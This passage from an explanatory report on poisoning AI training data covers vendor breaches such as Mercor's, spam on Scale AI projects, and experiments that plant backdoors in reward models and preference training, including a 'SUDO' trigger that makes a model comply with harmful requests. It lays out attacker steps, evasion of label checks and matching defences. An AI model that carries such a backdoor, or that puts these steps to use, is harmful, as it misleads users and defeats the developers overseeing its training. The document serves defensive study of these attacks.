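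Meta had still not resumed work with Mercor in July, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The article also summarises a financial document obtained by The Information, which shows that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of this came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Also in July, Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that investors were discussing a valuation of $20 billion, twice the figure from October 2025. By late November, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* described plans for an Asian office. Mercor evidently lost a large customer over the breach but kept growing, so fear of losing business may be a weaker incentive for vendor security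 than one would expect.

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack. Its *Security Update* (2026) says the new process used isolated environments and stronger security checks, and produced a clean version on 30 March. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 21 October attackers used LiteLLM's release process to publish another version that stole credentials. Any vendor still using LiteLLM that installed the newest version that day could have lost its credentials again.

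### Whether anyone changed the training data

On the public evidence, the Mercor case is a confidentiality breach. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken material and wanted money for copies of it. If the group had also altered a customer's training data, it might have threatened to say so, since that would frighten the customer more than theft. But a second intruder who wanted an alteration to work would keep quiet about it. Kannegieter says more sophisticated hackers may also have tried to get Mercor's data, but he admits this is speculation.

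The changes the intruders could have made depend on which logins they held and what those logins allowed. The tampered LiteLLM versions searched for database passwords and cloud keys, and such credentials often allow writing as well as reading. TechInformed notes that Mercor's projects can use Slack for messages and Airtable and Notion for shared tables and documents. An intruder with permission to edit the right systems at a vendor like Mercor could have tampered with data in several ways.

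The most obvious way to tamper with the data would be to edit finished items before the vendor delivered them. The vendor's records would still attribute each item to the expert who wrote it.

The intruder could instead edit the instructions. If the intruder adds one sentence to a shared document telling 200 retail experts to treat the Norvane as the standard choice for hard floors, the experts will write the poisoned conversations themselves, in 200 different styles. No file changes after submission, so a hash taken at submission would match. Pellard could catch this only by reading the instructions that the experts received.

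A change to a scoring rule could have an even larger effect. Vendors increasingly sell reinforcement-learning environments, simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task and receives a score. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint that comes with a rubric for judging slides. The model may attempt the same task many times. If an intruder added a point for recommending the Norvane to the rubric of a shopping environment, that single edit would raise the score of every attempt that recommended it. Whether the model would learn to do so depends on the rest of the rubric and on how often the product comes up.

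A theft that alters no data can still help an attacker poison training data later. Futurism reports that Mercor's contractors don't know whose AI they are training. This makes it hard for a bribed contractor to target a particular developer. Stolen project records might reveal the customer, the topics and the quality checks, which would cover most of the knowledge field on the abuse-case card.

Customers could rule out some tampering without relying on Mercor. An intruder who had access only to Mercor's systems, and only after 24 March, could not have altered data that customers had copied to their own storage before that date. Work in progress at the time is harder to check, because the only earlier copies may be on Mercor's machines. An investigator would want to know which stolen credentials allowed editing, when Mercor cancelled them, and whether anyone had used them to change undelivered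 work before then.

### The dispute over Chinese clients

Later in 2026, Mercor faced accusations over its choice of customers. A Forbes investigation, summarised in Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, found that American data companies, including Mercor, were working for both Chinese technology groups and American developers. Some of the contracts covered off-the-shelf datasets, which a vendor can sell to several buyers. Industry sources told Forbes that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies.

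The evidence about Mercor is more specific, but has gaps. Forbes described messages suggesting that an employee of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had made purchases, but didn't identify what Alibaba had bought. In November, ChinaTalk said it had seen data showing sales of software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Mercor's September guide used a model from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, but as EconoTimes points out, the guide doesn't identify any purchase by Alibaba. Anyone can download many of the Qwen models, so Mercor's use of one isn't evidence of a sale.

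In December, the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, two rival data companies, publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, as Куликова reported in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Foody confirmed that Mercor had Chinese clients but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue, and denied that Mercor had helped anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. ChinaTalk, citing Forbes, puts the share at 2% in the second quarter. The two figures may cover different periods. Mercor's revenue for the first half was $614 million, so 2% of one quarter would be less than about $12 million.

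Micro1 also has something to gain from accusing Mercor, because the two compete for the same customers. Inc. Russia reports that Micro1, too, sells some of its data to more than one buyer, at gross margins of 80% to 90%. Its founder says it doesn't sell to Chinese developers. Both companies have an interest in selling the same work repeatedly, so their dispute is about who the buyers are.

Critics worry that a vendor will learn what works from one customer and use it to help that customer's rival. They are not accusing vendors of poisoning data. ChinaTalk says American developers may pay four or five times as much for an exclusive product, but some know-how still reaches other clients because the vendor can avoid repeating its earlier mistakes.

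Such conflicts matter for data poisoning because they give a motive to people who already have write access. A vendor that depends on one large client might quietly favour that client in the data it sells to everyone else. ChinaTalk mentions a report that another American vendor, AfterQuery, gets half its revenue from Chinese business. That would give its Chinese customers far more influence than Mercor's, who account for 1% or 2% of revenue. Any large customer, in any country, can have this kind of influence, and so can owners. Dina raises a milder conflict-of-interest question about Mercor's purchase of Deeptune, a start-up in which Foody had personally invested.

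An intruder who poisons an off-the-shelf dataset reaches every company that buys it afterwards. But two buyers of the same version could compare hashes and discover that one of them had received an altered copy. A buyer of exclusive data can't make this check, because no other buyer has a copy.

### What a random sample can catch

Pellard can read some of each delivery before accepting it, whichever kind of vendor sent it. Suppose Pellard has grown and now fine-tunes its model on 100,000 conversations, 30,000 of them from one vendor. An intruder at the vendor has put praise for the Norvane into 250 of the vendor's conversations. The number is only illustrative, because the well-known experiment with 250 documents tested gibberish in pretraining, and nobody has shown that the same number would work here.

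The poisoned share of the delivery is 250 ÷ 30,000, or 0.83%. If Pellard picks 300 of the vendor's conversations at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned item is:

1 − (1 − 0.0083)^300 ≈ 92%

That sounds reassuring, but the reviewers also have to recognise the poisoned item when they read it. A favourable remark about a vacuum cleaner looks ordinary. If they recognise only one poisoned item in ten, the chance of detection falls to:

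1 − (1 − 0.0083 × 0.1)^300 ≈ 22%

The table gives the same calculation for two other samples.

| Sample | If reviewers recognise every poisoned item | If they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 300 from all 100,000 conversations | 53% | 7% |
| 300 from the vendor's 30,000 | 92% | 22% |
| 3,000 from the vendor's 30,000 | Over 99.9% | 92% |

Pellard therefore does better to sample each vendor's delivery separately than to mix the deliveries first, though it would have to do this for every vendor. Because its reviewers miss nine in ten poisoned items, it has to read ten times as many items as it would if they caught every one. Even if it read the whole delivery, it would flag about 25 poisoned items and leave 225 in place, unless the first discoveries led to a wider search.

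The 22% may be too high, because it is calculated as if each reading were an independent chance to notice the praise. All 250 items probably use the same kind of praise, so a reviewer who accepts one will probably accept the next. In the extreme case, the reviewers have a one-in-ten chance of recognising this kind of praise at all, and if they do, they recognise every example. The chance of detection then falls to 0.1 × 92%, or about 9%.

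False alarms make this harder. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of honest conversations, a sample of 300 would produce about three false alarms and, on average, 0.25 correctly flagged poisoned items. Pellard would mostly be investigating innocent writers, and its staff might soon stop taking the flags seriously.

Counting can work better than reading here, because the attack is easier to see in the total than in any single conversation. Suppose honest writers praise the Norvane in 0.2% of conversations, which would be 60 in a delivery of 30,000. The attacker's 250 bring the vendor's total to 310. The other 70,000 conversations contain about 140, so this vendor's conversations praise the Norvane about five times as often as the rest. A script can make this comparison for every product, so Pellard doesn't have to guess which one an attacker has chosen. But Pellard has to think of counting product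 mentions, and that count would miss a backdoor tied to some other pattern.

Pellard should also choose its sample after the delivery arrives. A cheating vendor that picks the 300 conversations, or knows which ones Pellard will read, can make sure those are clean.

### Certificates, contracts and audits

Large buyers usually ask a vendor for a security certificate before signing a contract. The certificate typically means an outside auditor has examined how the company handles logins, software and incidents. It makes carelessness less likely and saves each buyer from repeating the inspection. But it covers the company's procedures, not the truth of what its experts write, and it describes a past period. A vendor could have passed its examination in February 2026 and installed the tampered LiteLLM in March as a routine update. Pellard also couldn't learn from a certificate whether the vendor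 works for the Norvane's maker too.

A buyer might have learned more by asking whether the vendor fixes the exact version of each piece of software it installs. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026) reproduces LiteLLM's statement that customers who ran its official packaged image escaped the March attack, because the image used fixed versions and did not rely on the tampered packages. The October attackers published through the channel for packaged images as well. Users who stayed on an earlier version were safe, but those who automatically took the newest image were not. However, a company that fixes versions and never updates them also misses security patches.

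A contract can determine what Pellard learns after a break-in, though it can't prevent one. For the Norvane attack, useful terms would require the vendor to report a break-in within a day or two, keep its edit records, give each writer a consistent pseudonym, and disclose any other client that sells products the data discusses. Pellard would also want the right to reject a delivery and get the original submissions. Meta was able to stop its work with Mercor, which limited further exposure but couldn't retrieve anything already stolen. A small buyer like Pellard has less bargaining power and may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

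An audit lets the buyer, or someone it appoints, inspect the vendor's systems. Before a breach, auditors can check who can edit undelivered work, and they might find that 80 people can when only five need to. They could hardly have predicted a malicious update that appeared on one particular morning. After a breach, they can look for unexplained edits if the logs survive. Mercor rightly hired outside forensic investigators, but an investigation commissioned by the vendor may concentrate on stolen personal records and legal liability, so customers have to ask specifically about altered data.

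When a vendor has conflicting interests, disclosure and comparison with other vendors help more than any of these security measures. Pellard could commission the same 500 conversations from two companies and compare which products they recommend. A difference might reflect honest taste, but it would show Pellard which recommendations to investigate.

### Signed deliveries

The vendor can also sign each delivery, as Pellard's engineers sign their revisions. The signature protects the files against changes made after the vendor leaves them in the shared folder, but not against changes made before the vendor signs.

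The tampered versions of LiteLLM appeared in its usual place of publication, under its own name, so a user who checked only where the software came from would have accepted them. After the attack, LiteLLM published hashes for the versions it had verified. These hashes are useful because LiteLLM reviewed the files first, and an outside company, Veria Labs, independently checked the last 20 versions. If a process automatically hashes whatever it is about to publish, the hash will match a malicious file just as well as a clean one.

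A vendor should therefore sign or hash each conversation at submission rather than at delivery, and send the signature or hash to Pellard immediately. Legitimate editors will still correct spelling and facts, so the vendor has to submit each correction as a new version with the editor's pseudonym. Pellard can then examine those edits rather than all 30,000 conversations.

The private keys also need protection, because software like the tampered LiteLLM searches for such secrets. A vendor can keep a signing key in a separate device that signs files without revealing the key. An intruder who controls the connected machine may still be able to request signatures, but only while they have access, and the device can log each request.

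Early signing doesn't catch bribed writers or misleading instructions. To check the instructions, Pellard can keep its own signed copy and ask a few writers, through the vendor, to send back the version they received.

### The completed card

Another card already covers the bribed freelancer, so this one describes an intruder at an honest vendor who has the kind of access that stolen credentials can give.

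| Field | Compromised data vendor |
|---|---|
| Actor | An intruder in the vendor's systems, working for the Norvane's maker |
| Access | Permission to edit undelivered conversations, through a stolen login; the data then enters Pellard under the vendor's contract |
| Knowledge | Which project is Pellard's, what a normal conversation looks like and when the vendor delivers; nothing about the model |
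| Cost | The skill to break in or the price of a stolen login, plus the time to write about 250 plausible passages and the risk of prosecution |
| Steps | The intruder adds praise for the Norvane to finished conversations by honest writers; the vendor signs and delivers them; Pellard's sample misses them or its reviewers see nothing wrong; Pellard trains on them; if the preference takes hold, the assistant steers shoppers to a worse vacuum cleaner |
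| Trace | Login and edit records at the vendor, which the intruder may be able to change; a mismatch with the authors' original submissions, if anyone kept their hashes |
| Control | A hash of each conversation, which the vendor sends to Pellard when the author submits it; Pellard also compares product mentions across vendors before it accepts the delivery |

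## The labelling platform and its annotators: Scale AI and poisoned human feedback

Comparing a purchased conversation with the writer's original can expose an intruder's changes, but a rating has no such original. When Pellard sends two answers to a labelling platform, the label that comes back is one person's opinion, and a hash can't show whether that person meant it or even read the answers.

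An annotator who only rates items has little power over any one of them. But a platform may send Pellard's pairs to hundreds of people Pellard will never meet, and some of them will return bad labels for reasons unrelated to Pellard's model.

### Who returns bad labels

| Actor | What they can change | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Careless worker | The labels on their own items | To finish quickly |
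| Spammer | Their own items, with gibberish or arbitrary clicks | Pay for work they haven't done |
| Worker who pastes in a chatbot's output | Their own items | The same pay for less effort |
| Group running many accounts | Every item that reaches any of its accounts | Usually more pay, sometimes control over the result |
| Holder of a rented account | The items the platform gives to the account's real owner | Work the platform would refuse them, or a false name |
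| Platform operator | Every label, the instructions, and who sees which item | Revenue, and perhaps a favour to an owner or another client |
| Intruder in the platform | Whatever a stolen login allows, up to the operator's own access | Data to sell, a ransom or a planted preference |

The first three don't care what the model learns, so their work isn't data poisoning. A real poisoner may look more diligent than any of them. An annotator bribed by the Norvane's maker could work alone, under their own name, and rate all the other pairs carefully.

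Careless annotators tend to make random errors, which roughly cancel out. Pasting in a chatbot's judgments is worse, because if many workers ask the same chatbot which answer is better, their errors will share its biases.

Working conditions encourage both. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises a 2023 Bloomberg report on contractors who reviewed answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot, at great speed and for as little as $14 an hour. According to Fortune (2023), Google replied that it also used several other methods to improve the model. A researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026) said that Outlier, a platform owned by the training-data company Scale AI, has offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who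 worked for 12 of those hours would have 3.6 minutes per task.

### Spam on Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI hires freelancers through two platforms, Outlier and Remotasks, to write, label and rate training data. In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported on internal documents about one of Scale's projects for Google, which Scale staffed through a programme called "Bulba Experts". Bulba meant Bard, according to ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025).

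Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises Inc.'s findings. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of what the documents call spam: gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot. Former contractors said many spammers got paid anyway, and some of those Scale caught came back through a VPN, which hides a user's location. A former queue manager, who reviewed contributors' work, said Google's tasks often required particular degrees but nobody verified them. Supervisors used ZeroGPT to look for pasted chatbot text. Memos told staff to reject or remove contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela.

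This was an integrity problem, because false material entered a training project. Whether it reached Google is disputed. Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. The queue manager said there weren't enough people to catch the spammers. Neither account can settle this, because the contractors didn't see what Google received and Scale has a commercial reason to deny that anything got through. Landymore wonders whether the spam explains some of Google's poor AI search answers, but offers no evidence.

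The reports matter for data poisoning because someone who wanted to change how Bard behaved could have joined the same way the spammers did, though nobody in these accounts alleges that a spammer wanted this. A former contributor quoted by ArnoldIT said the project had no authentication at first. The queue manager also recalled that the Scale staff who assigned contributors once put 800 spammers into one team, where they spammed every task. Checks that compare workers with their teammates would have been little use there, because the teammates were spammers too.

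Buyers may also misjudge who does the work. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, on casilli.fr, describes an investigation by the news organisation Africa Uncensored that found highly qualified recruits sat idle for months while others kept doing the tasks for very low pay.

### Open documents and Meta's stake

According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider found that Scale also managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters read thousands of pages across 85 such documents. At least seven were confidential Google manuals that described Bard's weaknesses, such as trouble with complex questions, and included instructions for contractors on addressing them.

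That is a confidentiality breach, but it could also have become an integrity breach, because strangers could edit some of the files. Changing a rating manual could have led honest annotators to return the labels an attacker wanted. TechRepublic reports no hostile edits, and Scale could probably have checked for them, because Google Docs keeps a history of changes.

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta as its chief AI officer. Google stopped working with Scale after the deal, Landymore says. A developer has reason to leave a platform that a rival half owns, since the operator can read the developer's labelling instructions and learn what it is trying to improve. The operator could also alter the developer's labels, though nobody has accused Meta or Scale of that. The break may not have been complete or permanent, since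 The Straits Times still named Google and OpenAI as Outlier's clients in October 2026, but it didn't say when the work took place.

### The accusation that Scale spies on its trainers

On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Scale's Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelancers. According to the complaints, up to 19 trackers monitor them while they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale* reports that some trackers belong to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. Workers must also send identity documents and videos of their faces to Persona, a verification company, and noyb objects that they must do so repeatedly.

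Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says workers know about its practices and consent to them. It says it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect project information and pay people correctly, and that it doesn't sell workers' personal data.

Some projects also record the worker's screen. Volný's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) reports that terms Outlier published in August 2026 provide for a screenshot about once a minute, and notes that this system is separate from the trackers in the complaints. Scale says that contributors opt in and switch the recording on themselves.

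The complaints concern workers' privacy and don't allege that anyone altered training data. But a platform might use some of the disputed measures against the spammers and returning VPN users of 2023. An identity check could catch a person with ten accounts, and a screenshot might show a worker copying from a chatbot, but telling TikTok which page a worker has open has no clear benefit for label quality.

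### Poisoning the reward model

None of the Scale reports shows what bad labels do to a model, so the evidence on that has to come from experiments. A reward model gives each answer a score, r. Training adjusts the scores to fit annotators' choices under this rule:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2.2 points gives 90%. In the earlier example of 200 comparisons in which one answer flattered the Norvane more, 80 flipped labels turned an even split into 180 to 20. If the answers differ only in flattery, a reward model trained on the honest labels learns to score them equally, while one trained on the altered labels learns to score the more flattering answer ln(180 ÷ 20), or about 2.2 points, higher.

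Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested a more dangerous attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. The attacker wants a safety-trained model to comply with any harmful request that includes the trigger word "SUDO". The attacker is an annotator who both writes prompts and rates the answers, as annotators did for HH-RLHF, the public dataset used in the experiment. This annotator adds the trigger to the end of some harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better.

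Rando and Tramèr simulated this by adding the trigger to randomly chosen prompts and swapping the labels. They changed 0.5% of the pairs, or 212, and trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters. On ordinary prompts, it ranked the answers correctly 74.5% of the time, about as often as a clean model. When the prompt contained the trigger, the poisoned model's accuracy was 42.5%, compared with 73.3% for the clean model, so it usually scored the harmful answer higher. With 5% of the pairs poisoned, accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell to 28.2%, and poisoning 10% barely lowered it further. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations gave broadly similar results to poisoning at random, so an attacker may not need to choose pairs carefully.

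### From the reward model to the finished model

A poisoned reward model doesn't necessarily produce a poisoned assistant. Rando and Tramèr trained their assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which reinforces high-scoring answers but penalises the model for changing too much from its original version. The language model writes those answers itself, so the annotator can't supply them. If the model hardly ever gives a harmful reply after "SUDO", PPO has few such replies to reinforce.

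The backdoor appeared in the finished 7- and 13-billion-parameter models only when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the pairs, or roughly 2,100. That is ten times as many as it took to mislead the reward model. Poisoning 3% worked less well, and only if training made two passes over the data or the attacker targeted a single topic, murder. Rando and Tramèr concede that 5% may be impractical. They also assume that nobody checks the labels and that PPO reuses the prompts from the reward model's training.

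Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model without a separate reward model, making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, used DPO to compare 22 models. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested both DPO and training with a reward model, and examined the effect of also poisoning the fine-tuning conversations. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) includes a DPO test in which mentions of AI trigger negative remarks about it.

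| Experiment | Preference pairs changed | Access assumed | Effect on the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, PPO | 0.5% | Write prompts and rate the answers | No working backdoor |
| Rando and Tramèr, PPO | 5% | The same | Harmful answers after the trigger, at both model sizes |
| Fu and colleagues, DPO | 3% | Add a trigger to prompts and rewrite preferred answers | Mentions of a chosen name rise by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model |
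| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | 2% | Add a trigger to prompts and flip labels | The model complies with every harmful test request that contains the trigger |
| Sanderson and colleagues, PPO | 5% | The same | No meaningful effect |
| *BenchDoor*, DPO | 10% | Poison the preference pairs | Negative remarks about AI become more common on new prompts in both models tested |

The two PPO results at 5% conflict. Sanderson and colleagues used a smaller model (1.7 billion parameters), which may explain some of the difference. Another possible reason is that Rando and Tramèr also put the poisoned conversations into the earlier fine-tuning stage, for simplicity. They say the attack works without this step, but in Sanderson and colleagues' PPO tests, poisoning only the preference data or only the fine-tuning data failed, while poisoning both succeeded. Fine-tuning on poisoned conversations probably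 teaches the model to produce the harmful reply occasionally, which the reward can then reinforce.

With DPO, an attacker who poisoned only preference pairs had to poison 2% of them to affect the smaller model. An attacker who also poisoned 0.5% of the examples that teach the model to refuse, or about 22 conversations, got nearly the same result by poisoning 1% of the pairs or less. This is relevant to a case that Duddu and colleagues' framework left out, where the Norvane's maker bribes both a writer at the vendor and an annotator. Pellard might test each dataset separately, find neither harmful, and still end up with a poisoned model. However, the tests measured harmful answers, and nobody has shown that two poisoned datasets would combine in the same way to make a model praise a product.

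Fu and colleagues' study is closer to the Norvane case because they tried to insert brand names. Their trigger was an ordinary question, "What do you think?", at the end of the prompt. The results varied so much that an attacker could hardly have predicted them. In Llama-2-7b, the same method raised mentions of Starbucks by 95 percentage points and mentions of Tesla by four. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average rise across four names was 8 points for the smallest model and 54 for the largest. Without the trigger, most of the models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

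In the DPO test in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the models learned a preference from the poisoned pairs, but it carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts. A developer who checks only whether a model has absorbed a bad preference could therefore overestimate the damage. The poison is also hard to detect beforehand. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, describes attacks on DPO that needed to poison as little as 0.5% of the data and that simple searches for unusual items failed to stop.

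### Attackers who can only flip labels

In the experiments by Rando and Tramèr, Fu and colleagues, and Sanderson and colleagues, the attacker can add a trigger to the prompt. Pellard's annotators can't, because they rate finished pairs. The Norvane attack doesn't need an added trigger, since customers name the product themselves, but none of these experiments measures what an attacker could achieve by only flipping labels on unaltered text.

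An attacker who flips labels is limited to existing comparisons and, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains, has trouble predicting the effect of any one flip. But the paper shows that in a simplified form of DPO, each flip pushes training by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, however far training has progressed. An attacker can therefore work out in advance which flips add up to the desired change. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* shows how to replace a planned set of flips with a smaller one that produces the same reward model.

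Both calculations require a view of the whole dataset. The platform operator has that view and an intruder might, but an annotator sees only a few pairs at a time. The theory therefore suggests that the operator's access is more dangerous, but it has little bearing on the risk from a bribed annotator.

Some attackers can poison human feedback without going through a labelling platform. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn from users' upvotes and downvotes. An ordinary user prompts the model until it happens to give the answer they want, then upvotes it. This was enough to plant invented facts, false financial news and a tendency to write insecure code, and the changes affected every user. If Pellard put voting buttons under its assistant's replies and trained on the results, the Norvane's maker could rate answers as a customer and would then count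 as an external attacker.

### Majority voting

The simplest defence is to ask several annotators about each pair and keep the majority's answer. Suppose 10% of annotators are hostile, the platform assigns pairs at random, and honest annotators all agree. With three votes, the majority is wrong if two or three of the voters are hostile:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

With five votes, attackers need at least three hostile voters to decide the label, and their success rate falls to 0.9%. Pellard pays three or five times as much for labels and cuts the attackers' success rate from 10% to a small fraction of that.

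Honest annotators often disagree, though, and Rando and Tramèr mention that agreement in preference data is fairly low. Suppose 30% of honest annotators disagree with the honest majority on a difficult pair, and any result against that majority counts as wrong.

| Votes per pair | Wrong if all honest annotators agree and 10% of annotators are hostile | Wrong if 30% of honest annotators dissent and none are hostile | Wrong if 30% of honest annotators dissent and 10% of all annotators are hostile |
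|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 37% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 21.6% | 30.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16.3% | 26.7% |

On difficult pairs, the hostile annotators add 7 percentage points to the share of wrong results when each pair gets one vote, 9 with three votes and 10 with five. Extra votes still reduce the total number of wrong results, but they make the attackers slightly more influential because a close vote is easy to change. Pairs of answers about whether a vacuum cleaner is good are likely to be difficult.

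Voting also relies on annotators deciding independently. If 30% of annotators ask the same chatbot and repeat its answer, at least two of the three voters will be doing so on 21.6% of pairs. The chatbot's answer then decides the result, even though Pellard has paid for three votes.

### Accounts that choose their items

The 2.8% depends on random assignment. Pellard has 50,000 comparisons with three votes each, or 150,000 votes. In 100 of the Norvane comparisons, honest annotators would prefer the plainer answer. If 10% of accounts are hostile and the platform assigns pairs at random, the attackers will win about three of those 100. To win 80, they would need about 71% of the accounts on the project.

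If the platform lets workers browse a queue or skip pairs, colluding accounts can look for the Norvane and make sure that two of them vote on each chosen pair. They then win 80 comparisons with 160 votes, about 0.1% of the total. If those votes had fallen at random, we would expect less than one wrong majority in the entire dataset under the voting formula.

The colluders can rate everything else honestly, and the platform will pay them for it. Two accounts would be enough if each could vote on all 80 pairs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that data collectors can set a quota for each contributor, which forces an attacker to create and maintain more accounts. With a limit of five Norvane votes per account, the group would need 32 accounts.

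Platforms can also assign annotators non-randomly themselves. For example, one Scale team received 800 spammers. In a team like that, spammers would form the majority in most votes.

### Test questions and agreement scores

Many labelling projects mix in test questions whose answers the buyer already knows. These work well against spammers, because someone who clicks at random has about a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right. They are less effective at catching annotators who paste in answers from a chatbot, because the chatbot will probably get questions with clear answers right too.

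Test questions hardly work against a bribed annotator, who answers them all honestly. Pellard could include questions about the Norvane, but it would first have to decide which answer is correct. If reasonable customers disagree, the question tests whether annotators can guess Pellard's opinion, and those who fail may be the ones who know most about vacuum cleaners. A group with many accounts can also identify test questions by comparing the pairs each account is shown, since a pair that keeps turning up is probably a test.

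An agreement score measures how often an annotator matches the others who rated the same pairs. An attacker who casts five hostile votes among 1,000 loses at most half a percentage point, and can lose even less by choosing pairs whose two answers are of similar overall quality. Fu and colleagues prefer such pairs for a second attack that flips labels, because those flips are harder to notice. If two colluders vote together against one honest annotator, the honest annotator gets the worse score.

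Agreement scores can also do harm when nobody is attacking. Suppose an annotator with arthritis consistently prefers answers that say the Norvane is heavy, while most of her colleagues find it light enough and prefer the cheerful answer. If Pellard drops the 10% of annotators who agree least with the others, it may lose her and others who would struggle to carry the machine upstairs. The remaining labels are more consistent, but they train the model to play down the weight, as the Norvane's maker wanted.

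Pellard could review the work of annotators with low agreement instead of dismissing them. Asking them for a short explanation would help, since spammers usually can't give a reason as informative as "I can't lift it". Pellard could also keep the vote totals instead of recording only the winner, so that a two-to-one split counts for less in training than a unanimous vote. But colluders would then gain a little from every vote, even on pairs where they lose.

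A developer can also try to make training less sensitive to flipped labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes a form of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of flips. Pellard would have to choose that limit without knowing how many labels an attacker had changed.

### Identity checks and random assignment

Identity checks limit a group's power by making it harder to run many accounts. They work less well against rented accounts, because the real owner can pass the check and then hand over the login. A platform that verifies people only once will miss the swap, which is a reason to repeat the checks, as Outlier does. But according to Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français*, noyb considers the system disproportionate, partly because Persona may also collect workers' location, device and credit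 data. Even a perfect check wouldn't help Pellard detect a bribed annotator, because it only confirms who someone is.

Identity checks also create a store of personal data that attackers can steal. Volný reports that Outlier's privacy policy allows it to keep identity data for up to two years after a worker last uses the service. Mercor's contractors have already sued over personal records after its breach. Some honest workers will leave rather than send in a video of their face, and others may lack the right documents. Excluding whole countries is cruder still, because it removes all the honest workers there and loses their opinions, while a spammer can return by using a VPN.

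Random assignment stops colluders from choosing their items, but only if workers can't skip pairs freely. Some questions also need a person who speaks a particular language or has owned a pet, and the smaller the qualified group, the easier it is for a few accounts to make up a tenth of it. The buyer has to trust the operator to assign pairs randomly. Pellard could make the assignments itself if the platform gave each worker a consistent pseudonym, or it could send a sample of the same pairs to a second platform and compare the results.

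Rando and Tramèr also suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another rate the answers. If 10% of each group were hostile and the platform paired them at random, only 1% of pairs would have both a trigger and a hostile label. Another 9% would have the trigger with an honest label, so the reward model would mostly learn to ignore the trigger. Splitting the work wouldn't help against the Norvane attack, where honest customers supply the trigger by naming the product.

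### The completed card

The card describes a group with several accounts because one bribed annotator would usually be outvoted by the other two on a comparison. The control uses the same kind of count that Pellard uses for vendors. If honest annotators split evenly on the Norvane, about one in 32 of those who cast five votes on it would favour it every time. The 200 Norvane comparisons produce 600 votes, or five from each of 120 accounts, so Pellard would expect about four such accounts by chance, while the group alone would produce 32.

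| Field | Labelling platform and its annotators |
|---|---|
| Actor | A group that runs 32 accounts, some of them rented from verified workers, for the Norvane's maker |
| Access | The labels on pairs that reach its accounts, as paid tasks for the platform; it can't change the answers |
| Knowledge | The product names in each pair and which pairs its other accounts have; nothing about the reward model |
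| Cost | Rent for the accounts and many hours of honest rating to keep them in good standing, partly covered by the platform's pay |
| Steps | The accounts skip pairs until they find the Norvane, then cast two of the three votes for the flattering answer; Pellard trains its reward model on the results; if the preference carries over to the assistant, it steers shoppers to a worse vacuum cleaner |
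| Trace | Votes, skipped pairs and login details for each account, in the platform's records; Pellard has them only if the contract requires it |
| Control | Random assignment without free skipping and a limit on votes per product for each account; before training, Pellard counts each account's votes by product |

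## The upstream supply chain: dataset hubs, inherited models and generated data

Pellard pays its data vendor and its labelling platform, so it can ask for edit records and voting limits in their contracts. It paid nothing for its base model, and the model's makers probably don't know that Pellard exists.

In an upstream attack, someone corrupts a package (a dataset, a model or a tool) that a developer or its vendor later chooses to use. The attacker may be the publisher, one of the publisher's staff, or an outsider who has taken over the publisher's account. Every developer who downloads the package afterwards gets the corrupted version, with no extra work by the attacker.

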